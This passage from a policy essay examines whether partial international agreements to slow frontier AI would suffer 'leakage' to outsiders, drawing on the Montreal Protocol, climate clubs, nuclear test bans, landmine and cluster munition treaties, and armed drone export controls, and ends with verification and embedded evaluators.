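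Companies could have moved their CFC factories to non-parties, but the OECD found very few documented cases. Its consumption figures also suggest that leakage was low. Across 19 countries and the European Community, total consumption of CFCs and halons (a related group of chemicals), weighted by the damage each chemical does, fell from about 1.15 million tonnes in 1986 to 263,000 tonnes in 1994. Consumption rose in eight developing countries whose own limits had not yet started, most of all in China, but these increases equalled only about 6% of the reductions elsewhere. Part of those reductions came from Russia's economic collapse, but leaving Russia out raises the figure only to 7%. Leakage would therefore have been small even if the treaty had caused all the growth in consumption, and most of that growth would probably have happened anyway.

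Smuggling was also a problem. The OECD cites an estimate of 20,000 tonnes a year, less than 2% of what these countries used in 1986. Decades later, according to the campaign group EIA (2025), unexpected emissions of one CFC led the parties to identify a range of weaknesses in the Protocol's institutions.

The OECD thinks it is impossible to separate the trade restrictions' contribution to this success from that of the money, the technical help and public concern. The ozone problem was also unusually easy to solve. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that reasonable substitutes were available and that most countries expected to gain more than they spent. The American chemical company DuPont had announced in 1986 that alternatives could be on sale within five years, whereas no company has a substitute for frontier AI.

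### Why other countries believed the threat

Refusing to trade usually hurts both sides, so countries may not believe a threat to do it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that leakage itself made the Montreal Protocol's threat credible. If a large CFC producer had stayed outside, the parties' factories would have closed while the outsider took over their customers. Banning its products would have prevented this, so the parties would have been better off carrying out the threat than dropping it. Barrett says they never had to carry it out. The import ban was legally in force from 1990, but soon almost no countries were left to apply it to.

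The companies that made CFCs had little reason to resist the ozone treaty. Barrett notes that they were best placed to make the replacements, and the treaty created new markets for these as it phased out CFCs.

AI chip controls divide the industry differently. If the parties slow down, their AI developers are less likely to be overtaken when outsiders can't buy chips, but the chipmakers lose sales. A government that wants to keep the controls therefore has to resist pressure from some of its own most valuable companies, which was not true of the ban on importing CFCs.

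Barrett distinguishes two purposes of trade restrictions. They can cancel out leakage, as a charge on the carbon in imported steel does, or make staying outside a treaty so unpleasant that countries join. Restrictions meant to make countries join should be severe. But threats usually become less credible as they become more severe, and countries that consider the treaty unfair may retaliate.

### Climate clubs

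*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a club of countries that uses a tariff to get others to join. Members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, however cleanly the goods were made. *A Climate Club Approach to International Agreements* (2015) gives $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide as an example of a minimum price. Each country can reach that price through a tax, tradable permits or both.

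Nordhaus simulated which countries would join the club. Without penalties for non-members, the only stable groups barely cut emissions. With small tariffs, a large and stable group formed. A low tariff is enough if the carbon price is fairly low, but joining costs more as the price rises, so countries will accept a higher tariff to stay out. Depending on the carbon price and tariff, the club could attract every country, some countries or none.

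The main criticism is that Nordhaus assumes non-members won't retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, argue that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible, because countries refrain from imposing tariffs only when they expect others to do the same. They use a simple model in which each country decides whether to join a club whose members contribute to something that benefits everyone, trade freely with each other and impose tariffs on non-members.

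The following numbers are invented to show how retaliation changes the result. Each of 11 countries loses a net three points from its own contribution, before counting trade. Trade between any two countries is worth one point to each if neither imposes a tariff. If only one does, the trade is worth 1.1 points to that country and 0.5 to the other. If both do, it is worth 0.6 points to each.

| | Six of the other ten have joined | Nine of the other ten have joined |
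|---|---|---|
| Outsiders don't retaliate: payoff from joining | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| Outsiders don't retaliate: payoff from staying out | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Outsiders retaliate: payoff from joining | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Outsiders retaliate: payoff from staying out | 7.6 | 6.4 |

The table leaves out the benefit of other countries' contributions, which a country receives whether or not it joins. Without retaliation, a country gains by joining once six others have joined, but retaliation raises that number to nine. A small club's tariffs can therefore start a trade war without persuading anyone to join, while the same tariffs would work well for a club that was already large. This matters for AI because any early agreement will probably have few members, and China could answer a chip embargo by withholding materials that other countries need.

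### Why it is possible to withhold chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that AI chips are specialised and expensive, frontier developers need thousands of them, and the supply chain is highly concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A few governments working together can therefore cut off most of the supply.

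That makes withholding chips a stronger measure than withholding CFCs. South Korea raised its CFC production from a third of its needs to half in a year, and no country could do that with advanced chips. But South Korea joined because it feared losing customers, and an AI agreement would be less of a threat to outsiders' sales. China has a huge market at home, and its developers give many of their models away. Parties could stop their companies from paying for AI services run by outsiders, but stopping people from downloading a free model would be much harder. A ban on products made using outsiders' AI would be unworkable, for the same reason that the ozone treaty's parties gave up on banning electronics made with CFCs.

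### How well the American controls work

American controls on chip sales to China have clearly had an effect, since estimates of American chip production range from 25 to more than 100 times Huawei's. But Chinese developers still get American chips by smuggling them and renting them abroad.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, publicly acknowledged the smuggling for the first time on 3 December 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia had long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China this way.

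Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore. Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, at least five months after Huang learned of the investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang said that Nvidia follows the export rules but can't control how its chips move through the supply chain. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, adds that the company says it is strengthening its safeguards.

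Huang's admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, because making it was against Nvidia's interest, but it doesn't show how many chips get through. High black-market prices in China suggest that buyers there can get the chips, but that supply is scarce.

Renting is easier to measure. The Institute for Progress estimates that chips abroad provide 23% of China's computing power. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, called it unacceptable that Chinese developers were using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Scott listed remote access alongside smuggling, but most of this renting was legal until the new licensing rule in November. That rule can reduce renting quickly because data centres don't move and their owners know their customers. Smuggled chips are harder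 to stop because, once they leave the warehouse, nobody outside the smuggling network may know where they are.

A treaty could require better tracking. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would require each party to send inspectors a register of its large groups of chips every 90 days, with serial numbers where available, and to give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until an inspector certified that they had been destroyed. Rules like these might have helped investigators notice any missing chips in Singapore much sooner, but only if Singapore had joined the treaty.

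The controls can be useful even if some chips get through. Suppose the parties give up 50 units of development and, without controls, outsiders would add 20, a leakage rate of 40%. If each unit is three times as risky outside the agreement, the agreement increases total risk when leakage exceeds 33%, so here it does harm. If controls stop outsiders from getting 70% of the extra chips they need, outsiders can add only six units. Leakage then falls to 12%, and the agreement reduces risk.

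Existing chip smuggling is part of the coverage gap, but a slowdown could well cause more smuggling. A Chinese developer with a real chance of taking the lead would pay more for smuggled chips than one that expects to stay behind.

### China outside or inside

Amodei would have democracies pace their AI development together while keeping chip controls on China. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want China inside the agreement from the start. In their plan, the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitors those above 10²². The upper limit is about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

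Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, someone else would catch up in a couple of years, unless the two countries also enforced the pause on the rest of the world. The draft treaty on the book's website therefore has a "presumption of denial" for sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties. Other advanced chips would also need authorisation. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, the parties could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres.

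| | Montreal Protocol | Amodei's plan | MIRI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts limits | The main CFC producers, later nearly everyone | Companies in democracies | The United States and China, then as many states as possible |
| What outsiders can't get | CFCs, and access to the parties' markets for CFCs and products containing them | Advanced chips and chip-making equipment, in China's case | AI chips and the equipment to make them |
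| How an outsider can end the restrictions | Join, or comply without joining | Cooperating on safety doesn't end them | Join and accept monitoring |

Chip controls would be far more effective under MIRI's plan because China would enforce them, so a third country would have nowhere outside the agreement to buy large numbers of advanced chips. If China doesn't join, Huawei can keep supplying Chinese developers and could in time sell to other outsiders. But Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, whereas Amodei's controls are largely in place.

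The two plans also use the restrictions for different purposes. MIRI's restrictions, like the ozone treaty's, are meant to reduce leakage and to get states to join. Amodei's can only reduce leakage, because China would remain under them even if it cooperated on safety. The United States could use them to persuade China to accept limits only if it were willing to relax the restrictions in return.

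MIRI's plan might have a legitimacy problem. Barrett recalls that when Britain took climate change to the UN Security Council, many countries without a seat there were angry that a small group might decide for everyone. In Scher and colleagues' version of the plan, the council that runs the agreement begins with only the United States and China. In the version on the book's website, the council has 15 members, with five seats reserved for the Security Council's permanent members. Under either version, countries such as India and Japan would depend on decisions in which they might have no vote.

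Bombing a data centre is also a much less credible threat than refusing to sell chips, especially if the outsider has nuclear weapons. MIRI's researchers would presumably reply that countries would carry out the threat if they were convinced they were about to die. That may be right, but then the threat works only if outsiders believe the parties are convinced of the danger.

### Why denial gets weaker over time

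A country that can't buy chips has more reason to learn to make them. Suppose an outsider that could buy freely would have 10 units of computing power this year, growing by 30% a year. Controls reduce its supply to 4 units, but it invests heavily in its own factories, and its supply then grows by 60% a year. It has 10 units instead of 17 after two years, 26 instead of 29 after four, and 42 instead of 37 after five. By then it also no longer needs anything from the parties, so they can no longer threaten it.

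These growth rates are invented, and the crossover could come much later or never. China wanted its own chip industry before the controls began, so only part of its investment is a response to them. Controls on chip-making equipment also slow the factories that a chip shortage encourages China to build. Still, the example shows that the case for denial depends on how long it has to last. If the most dangerous period is the next two or three years, as the AI Futures Project expects, a state that becomes self-sufficient in five years does so too late to undo the benefit. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, which would give determined outsiders plenty of time to become self-sufficient.

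The controls may also convince the excluded state that the agreement's real purpose is to keep it weak. A government that believes this may race harder than the loss of chips alone would make it, refuse inspections and treat every safety proposal as a trick. Assurances from the parties may not change its mind. Under Amodei's plan, China would be right to believe this, since one stated aim is to stop authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

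The parties' own actions would probably matter more. If American companies visibly slowed down while the controls stayed in place, China would have some evidence that the United States was worried about AI and not just about China. It would have no such evidence if those companies kept racing. The ozone treaty had an advantage here because rich countries cut first and deepest, and every country eventually had to reach the same end point.

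Selling China as many chips as it wants would avoid giving offence, but it would also give China the means to overtake, within months, a United States that had slowed down. A better compromise might be to keep restricting chip-making equipment, which determines whether an outsider can become independent, while offering supervised access to computing power for everyday uses. The ozone treaty did something similar by allowing an extra 15% of production, which supplied countries that might otherwise have built their own factories.

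Rented computing power suits this purpose better than purchased chips, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, while a seller can't easily get its chips back. The remote access that senators want to end could therefore become one of the main benefits an agreement offers. The agreement would first need reliable ways to tell whether a customer is training a new model or only running an existing one. The draft treaty lists several candidates, including using inspectors, measuring power use and repeating a sample of the declared work, but leaves the choice to its technical staff.

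### Sharing the benefits

States might also stay out of the race because they can get much of what they want without racing. Scher and colleagues suggest offering member states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Tan's model, in which a guaranteed share of the prize reduces the pressure to finish first, supports this approach.

The Multilateral Fund is an encouraging precedent, but its task was much easier. It covered the extra cost to factories of complying, and Barrett reports that contributions had reached only $2.27 billion by July 2007. No one can calculate what a government loses by giving up its own frontier AI, because the loss includes military security and independence as well as money. Access to good models might be enough compensation for a middle power that could never have led in frontier AI, but probably not for China.

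An outsider would also have to trust the offer of access. Other governments saw how quickly they could lose access when the June order led Anthropic to withdraw its best models. A promise of access would need some protection against sudden withdrawal to be worth much, such as data centres on the recipient's own territory. But more secure access would also be harder for the parties to withdraw if the recipient started training a frontier model.

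Sharing the models themselves has another drawback, because recipients can use distillation to train their own. Sharing the results of AI, such as new medicines, or offering supervised AI services would be safer, though states that want independence would value these less.

The terms can differ between outsiders. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a later deadline and lower tariffs for developing countries with low emissions, but no concessions for the largest emitters. An AI agreement could likewise offer easier terms to states with little computing power, which add little risk, and keep its strictest terms for those that could reach the frontier.

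### Commitments that wait for others

An agreement can also avoid leakage at the start by taking effect only once enough parties have joined. Until then, no party gives up anything that outsiders could take over.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this approach to trade penalties in a laboratory experiment. In some groups, one player's vote was enough to link trade to contributions for everyone. In others, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it to make joining worthwhile for the rest. Groups with the higher requirement tried the link less often, but were more likely to succeed when they did, and they did better overall. Barrett and Dannenberg say the ozone treaty had a similar design.

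Promising to do more if others act is not enough by itself to make them act. In 2007 the European Union pledged to cut emissions by 20% unconditionally, and by 30% if the United States and other industrialised countries matched it. Those countries would have had to make a deep cut in return for an extra ten percentage points from Europe, and they lost nothing by refusing. Earlier European offers in 1992 and at Kyoto had failed in much the same way. Barrett concludes that making Kyoto's limits depend on how many countries ratified also did little to change behaviour. Conditional promises also need enforcement. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* shows that if countries are free to go back on a promise to match each other's cuts, they behave as if nobody had made it.

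Conditional commitments may work better for AI than for climate change, because so few participants matter. An American company's decision to slow down would greatly benefit its closest competitors, and each could reasonably demand the same from the others. It makes sense to set the threshold for the commitments to take effect by computing power instead of by the number of countries, since a hundred signatures from states without large data centres would change very little.

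The threshold also determines who has a veto. If the United States has 75% of the world's AI computing power and China has 15%, an agreement that takes effect once its members hold 80% could start without China, but one that requires 90% could not. The higher threshold would prevent the largest leak, but it would also let China delay the agreement or demand chips in return for joining. Until the agreement took effect, everyone could keep racing, and some might speed up to be further ahead when the limits began. Parties could reduce that problem by starting inspections and safety standards immediately and making only the limits on development depend on the threshold.

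## Arms treaties and the states that stayed outside them

Most arms treaties can't cut outsiders off from valuable markets, as the ozone treaty could, so a state that stays outside one often loses little except other countries' good opinion. Some outsiders have held back anyway, and others have carried on as before. In one case, armed drones, an outsider sold more because the United States sold less.

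### Atmospheric nuclear tests

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground. France and China refused to join, and China denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to protect the three powers' nuclear monopoly. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, and together they carried out more than 60 such tests after 1963.

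Almost all of this was probably a coverage gap. France had tested its first bomb in 1960, and it moved its programme to the South Pacific because Algeria, where it had been testing, became independent. China's programme dated from the 1950s, and its first test was only a year away when the treaty was signed. The treaty also seems unlikely to have caused extra tests. Governments test bombs to find out whether their own designs work, so cancelling an American test did not create demand for a French or Chinese one.

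The treaty moved tests from the air to underground, where the United States alone carried out about 700 more. This greatly reduced radioactive fallout, the main worry for most of the public, but did little to slow the development of new weapons. Something similar could happen if an AI agreement capped the size of training runs and companies worked on making smaller runs more powerful. That could undo as much of the benefit as leakage would, although it would not be leakage, because the parties would be doing it themselves.

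The treaty may eventually have helped to end French atmospheric testing. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over fallout, a complaint that would have carried less weight if the United States and the Soviet Union had still been testing in the atmosphere. The next year France said it would move its tests underground. But France was able to do that by then, and both France and China, which first tested underground in 1969, gave up atmospheric tests only once they had that alternative. France stopped 11 years after the treaty and China 17 years after.

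### Nuclear tests since 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. It has 188 signatures but is not in force because nine states whose ratification is required have not ratified it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The nine include the United States, China and Russia. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. All nine are strictly still outsiders, but *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (Arms Control Association, 2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, notes that those that signed have a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed.

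Governments have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, nearly all of them before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested since then. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998 and then stopped, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

Self-interest explains some of this restraint, and stigma may too. The United States carried out more than half of all nuclear tests and has other ways to check its warheads, which its Department of Energy uses all the time (Lewis and Stein 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports a consensus among specialists that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. A test ban therefore protects the leader's advantage by stopping everyone from learning through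 tests. An AI slowdown without China would do the opposite, since Chinese developers would keep learning while American ones waited.

Each country's restraint also depends on the others'. This is probably the clearest case of negative leakage among arms agreements, but that dependence makes the moratorium fragile. On 29 October 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein explain that nobody could tell whether he meant nuclear explosions or flights of the missiles that carry the warheads, and that later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify it.

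In 2026 the United States alleged that China had set off a very small nuclear explosion in June 2020. The Arms Control Association says the seismic data are inconclusive. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Russia and China deny testing, and that the UN warned any new test could trigger tests by others.

Russia's foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti's *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). Vesti also reported that in mid-November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to international organisations in Vienna, said Russia wanted countries to keep to their moratoria but would respond if the United States or anyone else tested.

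Accusations that nobody has been able to confirm now threaten a 30-year-old moratorium on nuclear testing. A secret training run would be at least as hard to confirm as a very small nuclear explosion, so an AI agreement that relied on each side matching the other's restraint could fail in the same way.

### Landmines

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or disturbs them. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas never joined. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), an annual survey by campaigners against these weapons, tracks what states outside the treaty have done.

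| Activity | Outsiders' conduct |
|---|---|
| Exports | At least nine adopted formal moratoria, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan |
| Production | Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States stopped. Twelve others have not ruled it out, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be active |
| Use | Myanmar has laid mines every year since 1999. Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine, and Iran and North Korea have reportedly laid them along their borders |
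| Stockpiles | The estimated total fell from about 160 million in 1999 to perhaps less than 50 million |

The trade in mines nearly disappeared. From 1999 until late 2024, the survey never conclusively documented a transfer between states. Some cases were suspicious, such as the Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000 that deminers found in Afghanistan, although Iran says it stopped exporting in 1997. But there is no sign that outsiders took over the business the parties' factories gave up, so leakage was probably close to zero.

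One revised figure, for China, accounts for about 105 million of the drop of roughly 110 million in stockpiled mines. Researchers once estimated that China had 110 million mines, but in 2014 China told them it had fewer than five million. China may have destroyed many mines, or the first estimate may have been far too high, in which case the actual fall was much smaller. It is also unclear how China counts containers that hold several mines each.

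American policy on mines has reversed repeatedly. The United States stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty. In 2020 the Trump administration rolled back a ban on producing them, and in June 2022 the Biden administration restored it and promised not to export mines. In November 2024 the same administration announced that it was sending mines to Ukraine, which was not allowed to accept them because it had joined the treaty.

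In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty because of the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus, and Finland followed in April. All five had left by late February 2026. They were the first countries to do so, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Ukraine also announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the rules do not allow this. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (Rising, 2026) reports that 162 countries are still bound, including Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which joined recently.

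Several of the armies involved had said they could do without mines. In January 2024, Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving the treaty, and their commander said other weapons were far more effective. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was no current need to leave. Finland's military had said in 2022 that it did not see mines as a critical capability. The politicians may have wanted to keep every option open, or to show Russia and their own voters that they were serious about defence.

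The mine ban treaty did not stop Russia from using mines, but Russia's conduct helped persuade five parties to leave. Similarly, an AI agreement can collapse if its parties come to feel threatened by what outsiders do, even if the agreement did not cause outsiders to do it.

### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Some fail to explode immediately and kill civilians later. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which took effect in 2010, bans them completely and has more than 110 parties. The United States, Russia, China, Ukraine, India and Israel did not join.

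The United States used cluster munitions heavily in Iraq in 2003. After other countries signed the convention banning them in 2008, researchers reported only one American use, a strike in Yemen in 2009. Congress barred exports of types that left more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making cluster munitions in 2016, a year after Singapore's main arms company did. But the American government never gave up the right to use them. A 2008 policy would have ended the use of its less reliable types after 2018, but the Pentagon dropped that deadline in 2017.

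Other outsiders showed much less restraint. Syria's government used cluster munitions repeatedly in its civil war. Russia has used them widely in Ukraine since 2022, and Ukraine has used them too. In July 2023 President Biden set aside the export restriction and began sending them to Ukraine, mainly because Ukraine was running short of ordinary artillery shells. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention.

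American restraint had therefore lasted through wars against insurgents, in which a weapon that scatters explosives over a wide area was of limited use and could easily turn the population against American troops. It ended when a large artillery war created the first serious military need for the stockpile. The convention may still have discouraged some strikes and sales in the years between, and the closure of Textron's production line left the United States relying on old stocks.

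### Armed drones

Armed drones are the best example of leakage in this group, although the rule that caused it restricted exports and no state had agreed to stop building the weapon. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier countries that dates from 1987, are supposed to refuse most exports of systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. They designed the rule for missiles, but it also covered large American drones such as the Reaper. For years, the United States sold armed drones only to Britain.

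China is not a member of the control regime. Before 2011 only three countries had armed drones, according to DroneXL's *China is a major exporter of armed drones* (2020), which summarises research by Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann. By 2020 China had 11 customers. Some had tried to buy American drones first. The United States refused to sell armed drones to Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, for example, and both bought Chinese ones. E-IR's *Kill Empowerment* argues that the control regime supported China's entry into the market.

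Nobody has measured the leakage rate. Counting every Chinese sale would overstate it, because Chinese drones were also much cheaper and some buyers would have chosen them anyway. Suppose ten governments ask for American drones, the United States refuses them all, and six buy Chinese ones. If two of the six would have bought Chinese drones anyway, the other four sales are leakage, a rate of 40%. If each Chinese sale does twice as much harm as an American one would have, perhaps because it comes with fewer conditions on use, the break-even rate is 50% and the restriction still reduces harm. If each does three times as much harm, the break-even rate is 33% and the restriction increases harm.

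Armed drones would also have spread without the restriction. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, studied their spread from 1994 to 2019 and found that security threats such as terrorism were not the only cause. According to *Drone Proliferation* (2017), a report from the American think tank CNAS, more than 30 countries had armed drones or were developing them by 2017, and more were learning to make their own.

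Turkey has since become the largest drone exporter, ahead of China and the United States, according to War on the Rocks. Turkey belongs to the control regime, but its best-known drone is too small for the strictest rule to apply. Turkey's success suggests that much of the demand was for a cheap, adequate drone, which the United States was not offering anyone.

The drone market also shows how leakage can last longer than the restriction that caused it. In 2020 the United States reinterpreted the rules so it could sell more large drones. By then China had customers, production lines and drones that had been used in combat. E-IR expected the change to bring more drones onto the world market, which would mean American sales on top of Chinese ones. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* reports that countries are producing and exporting armed drones at much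 higher rates than before, though it attributes this to current wars and states building up their arsenals.

An outsider's extra AI development might continue after the agreement ended, contrary to the assumption in the worked example at the start. A developer that had used a slowdown to win customers and build data centres would still have them.

### Why outsiders sometimes hold back

Stigma makes a weapon embarrassing to own or sell. In a collection of statements by states outside the Mine Ban Treaty, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), China says it accepts the treaty's principles and Azerbaijan says it is committed to a world without antipersonnel mines. Such statements are easy to make, but critics can quote them when a government acts differently. They have little effect on a government that has stopped caring what critics think, as Myanmar's army apparently has.

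Treaties can also shrink the market for a weapon. When more than a hundred countries stop buying it, its manufacturers have fewer sales to cover the cost of a production line. Some banks and pension funds also refused to invest in companies that made cluster munitions. That matters much more to a company like Textron, which has shareholders and many other products, than to a state-owned arms factory in Russia.

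Allies have some influence because their armies fight together. Until the withdrawals, every NATO member except the United States belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids its parties to help others use mines. American troops who laid mines in a joint operation could have put their partners in legal difficulty. But allies' objections often achieve little. On 29 November 2024 more than two dozen countries, including several American allies, issued a joint statement of "deep concern" about mine transfers, and the United States announced another transfer three days later.

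Domestic campaigns can change a country's policy even when its government refuses to sign a treaty. American campaigners never got the United States to join the landmine or cluster munition treaties, but they found supporters in Congress, which banned mine exports in 1992 and later restricted cluster munition exports. No independent campaign could put similar pressure on the Chinese or Russian government.

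### Did the treaties cause the restraint?

States outside the treaties may have given up these weapons mainly because they had little use for them. It is hard to tell how much the treaties influenced these states, because a government would behave the same way whether it did not want a weapon or was ashamed to use it.

American landmine exports stopped in 1992 and the world trade had largely ended by the mid-1990s, so a treaty that took effect in 1999 can't have started the decline. The campaign that produced the treaty may also have caused the decline. If so, an AI agreement that only copied the treaty's text would not get the same result, because the public pressure came before the treaty.

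At least nine outsiders adopted moratoria on exporting mines, but only four stopped producing them, and almost all kept a stockpile. A simple mine sells for a few dollars, so the exporters lost very little money, and they mostly kept the mines they might need in a war. This pattern fits the idea that stigma can change states' behaviour when they have little to lose, but it gives little reason to think the same holds when they have a lot to lose.

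The war in Ukraine tested the stigma more harshly because it suddenly made both mines and cluster munitions more valuable. Stigma did not outweigh military need for the United States, which departed from its export policies, or for the five European countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty. But most of the treaty's parties stayed, including many with dangerous neighbours, which suggests that the norm had some force, though less than its supporters had hoped.

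Comparing parties with outsiders does not solve the problem, because states choose whether to join, and those that expect to need a weapon tend to stay outside. Outsiders would therefore use more mines than parties even if the treaty had no effect.

### Would frontier AI be different?

States outside the treaties held back most often when the weapon had little value to them, when they had a legal alternative, or when they expected others to show the same restraint. They were also more likely to hold back if other countries could see what they were doing.

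| Condition | Arms example | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping costs outsiders little | Mine exports | No. The military and commercial value is high |
| There is a good alternative | Underground nuclear tests | Partly. Existing models are enough for many uses |
| Others can see what outsiders do | Atmospheric nuclear tests | Partly. Satellites can find large data centres but can't tell what they are training |
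| The victims are easy to see | Landmines and cluster munitions | Not yet, at least for the largest dangers |
| Outsiders depend on the parties for trade | Textron's investors and customers | Yes for advanced chips, much less for sales |
| Rivals hold back too | Nuclear tests | Only if the main rivals take part |

The first condition is probably the most important, and frontier AI clearly doesn't meet it. The United States sent cluster munitions to an ally that was short of shells despite the stigma against them, so stigma is unlikely to keep China from training a model that might put it ahead.

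Stigma also takes a long time to work. France kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere for 11 years after the Partial Test Ban Treaty. If the AI Futures Project is right that the crucial period for AI is 2027 and 2028, states outside an agreement would have little time to accept a new norm.

One important reason AI might go better is that a country that loses control of an AI system endangers itself, while a country that lays mines mostly endangers other people. An outsider convinced of this danger would have a selfish reason to slow down, even if nobody shamed it into doing so. The parties could help by publishing the evidence that alarmed them, though China's leaders may distrust it coming from a rival that restricts their access to chips.

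The arms cases offer only limited support for critics of partial agreements. Leakage was probably close to zero for atmospheric tests and landmines, and there is no good evidence of much leakage for cluster munitions. It was substantial only for drones, where the United States refused to sell a product that customers wanted and China could supply a close substitute.

The risk of leakage therefore depends on what an AI agreement restricts. If the parties stopped selling their best existing models, Chinese developers could take over much of the business, as Chinese manufacturers did with drones. If the parties slowed only the training of stronger models, the nuclear comparison would be closer, because cancelling a training run does not by itself create a customer for another developer.

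## What a partial agreement builds for a later, wider one

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect, but the countries that signed it have built most of a worldwide network to detect violations. The finished network will have 337 stations and laboratories in 89 countries, and about 300 already operate. Some stations monitor for explosions underground, in the oceans or in the atmosphere, while others sample the air for radioactive material.

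The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The first, in 2006, was smaller than a kiloton, and the network was little more than half finished, but over 20 seismic stations recorded the explosion. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon, which helped confirm that the explosion was nuclear. A station in Japan found xenon 55 days after the 2013 test. No station found any after the 2009 test, though the seismic signal was clear.

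Defenders of partial AI agreements hope that, even if leakage cancelled much of the immediate benefit, the parties would gain trained people and tested methods that would help a wider agreement start sooner and work better. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gives them some support. The United States never ratified it, yet hosts monitoring stations and pays about a fifth of the monitoring network's costs, so governments will sometimes invest in verification before any limits bind them.

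But nuclear tests are much easier to monitor from a distance than AI training. North Korea never signed the treaty, but its tests could still be detected because their shock waves crossed its borders. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its chips are computing. Monitoring methods that work inside the parties' data centres would therefore reveal little about an outsider's until the outsider agreed to use them.

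Some of the network's methods are also older than the treaty. An international group of scientists began planning a global seismic network in 1976 and ran trials long before the treaty opened for signature in 1996. But because the treaty is not in force, governments still have no right to send inspectors to a suspected test site. That is one reason the American allegation of a very small Chinese test in 2020 remains unresolved.

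### Evaluators and auditors

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, who would see a company's internal models, logs and communications. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) calls them the most obvious way to check whether companies are really pacing. Amodei says Anthropic had begun working with some by November.

Anthropic already had some practice in showing confidential evidence to outside reviewers. In 2025 it gave the evaluation group METR unredacted internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees, so that METR could review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In the published review, METR (2025) tried to mark each conclusion that relied on evidence readers couldn't see. A wider agreement would need conventions like this, because neither American nor Chinese companies would let inspectors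 publish the companies' methods.

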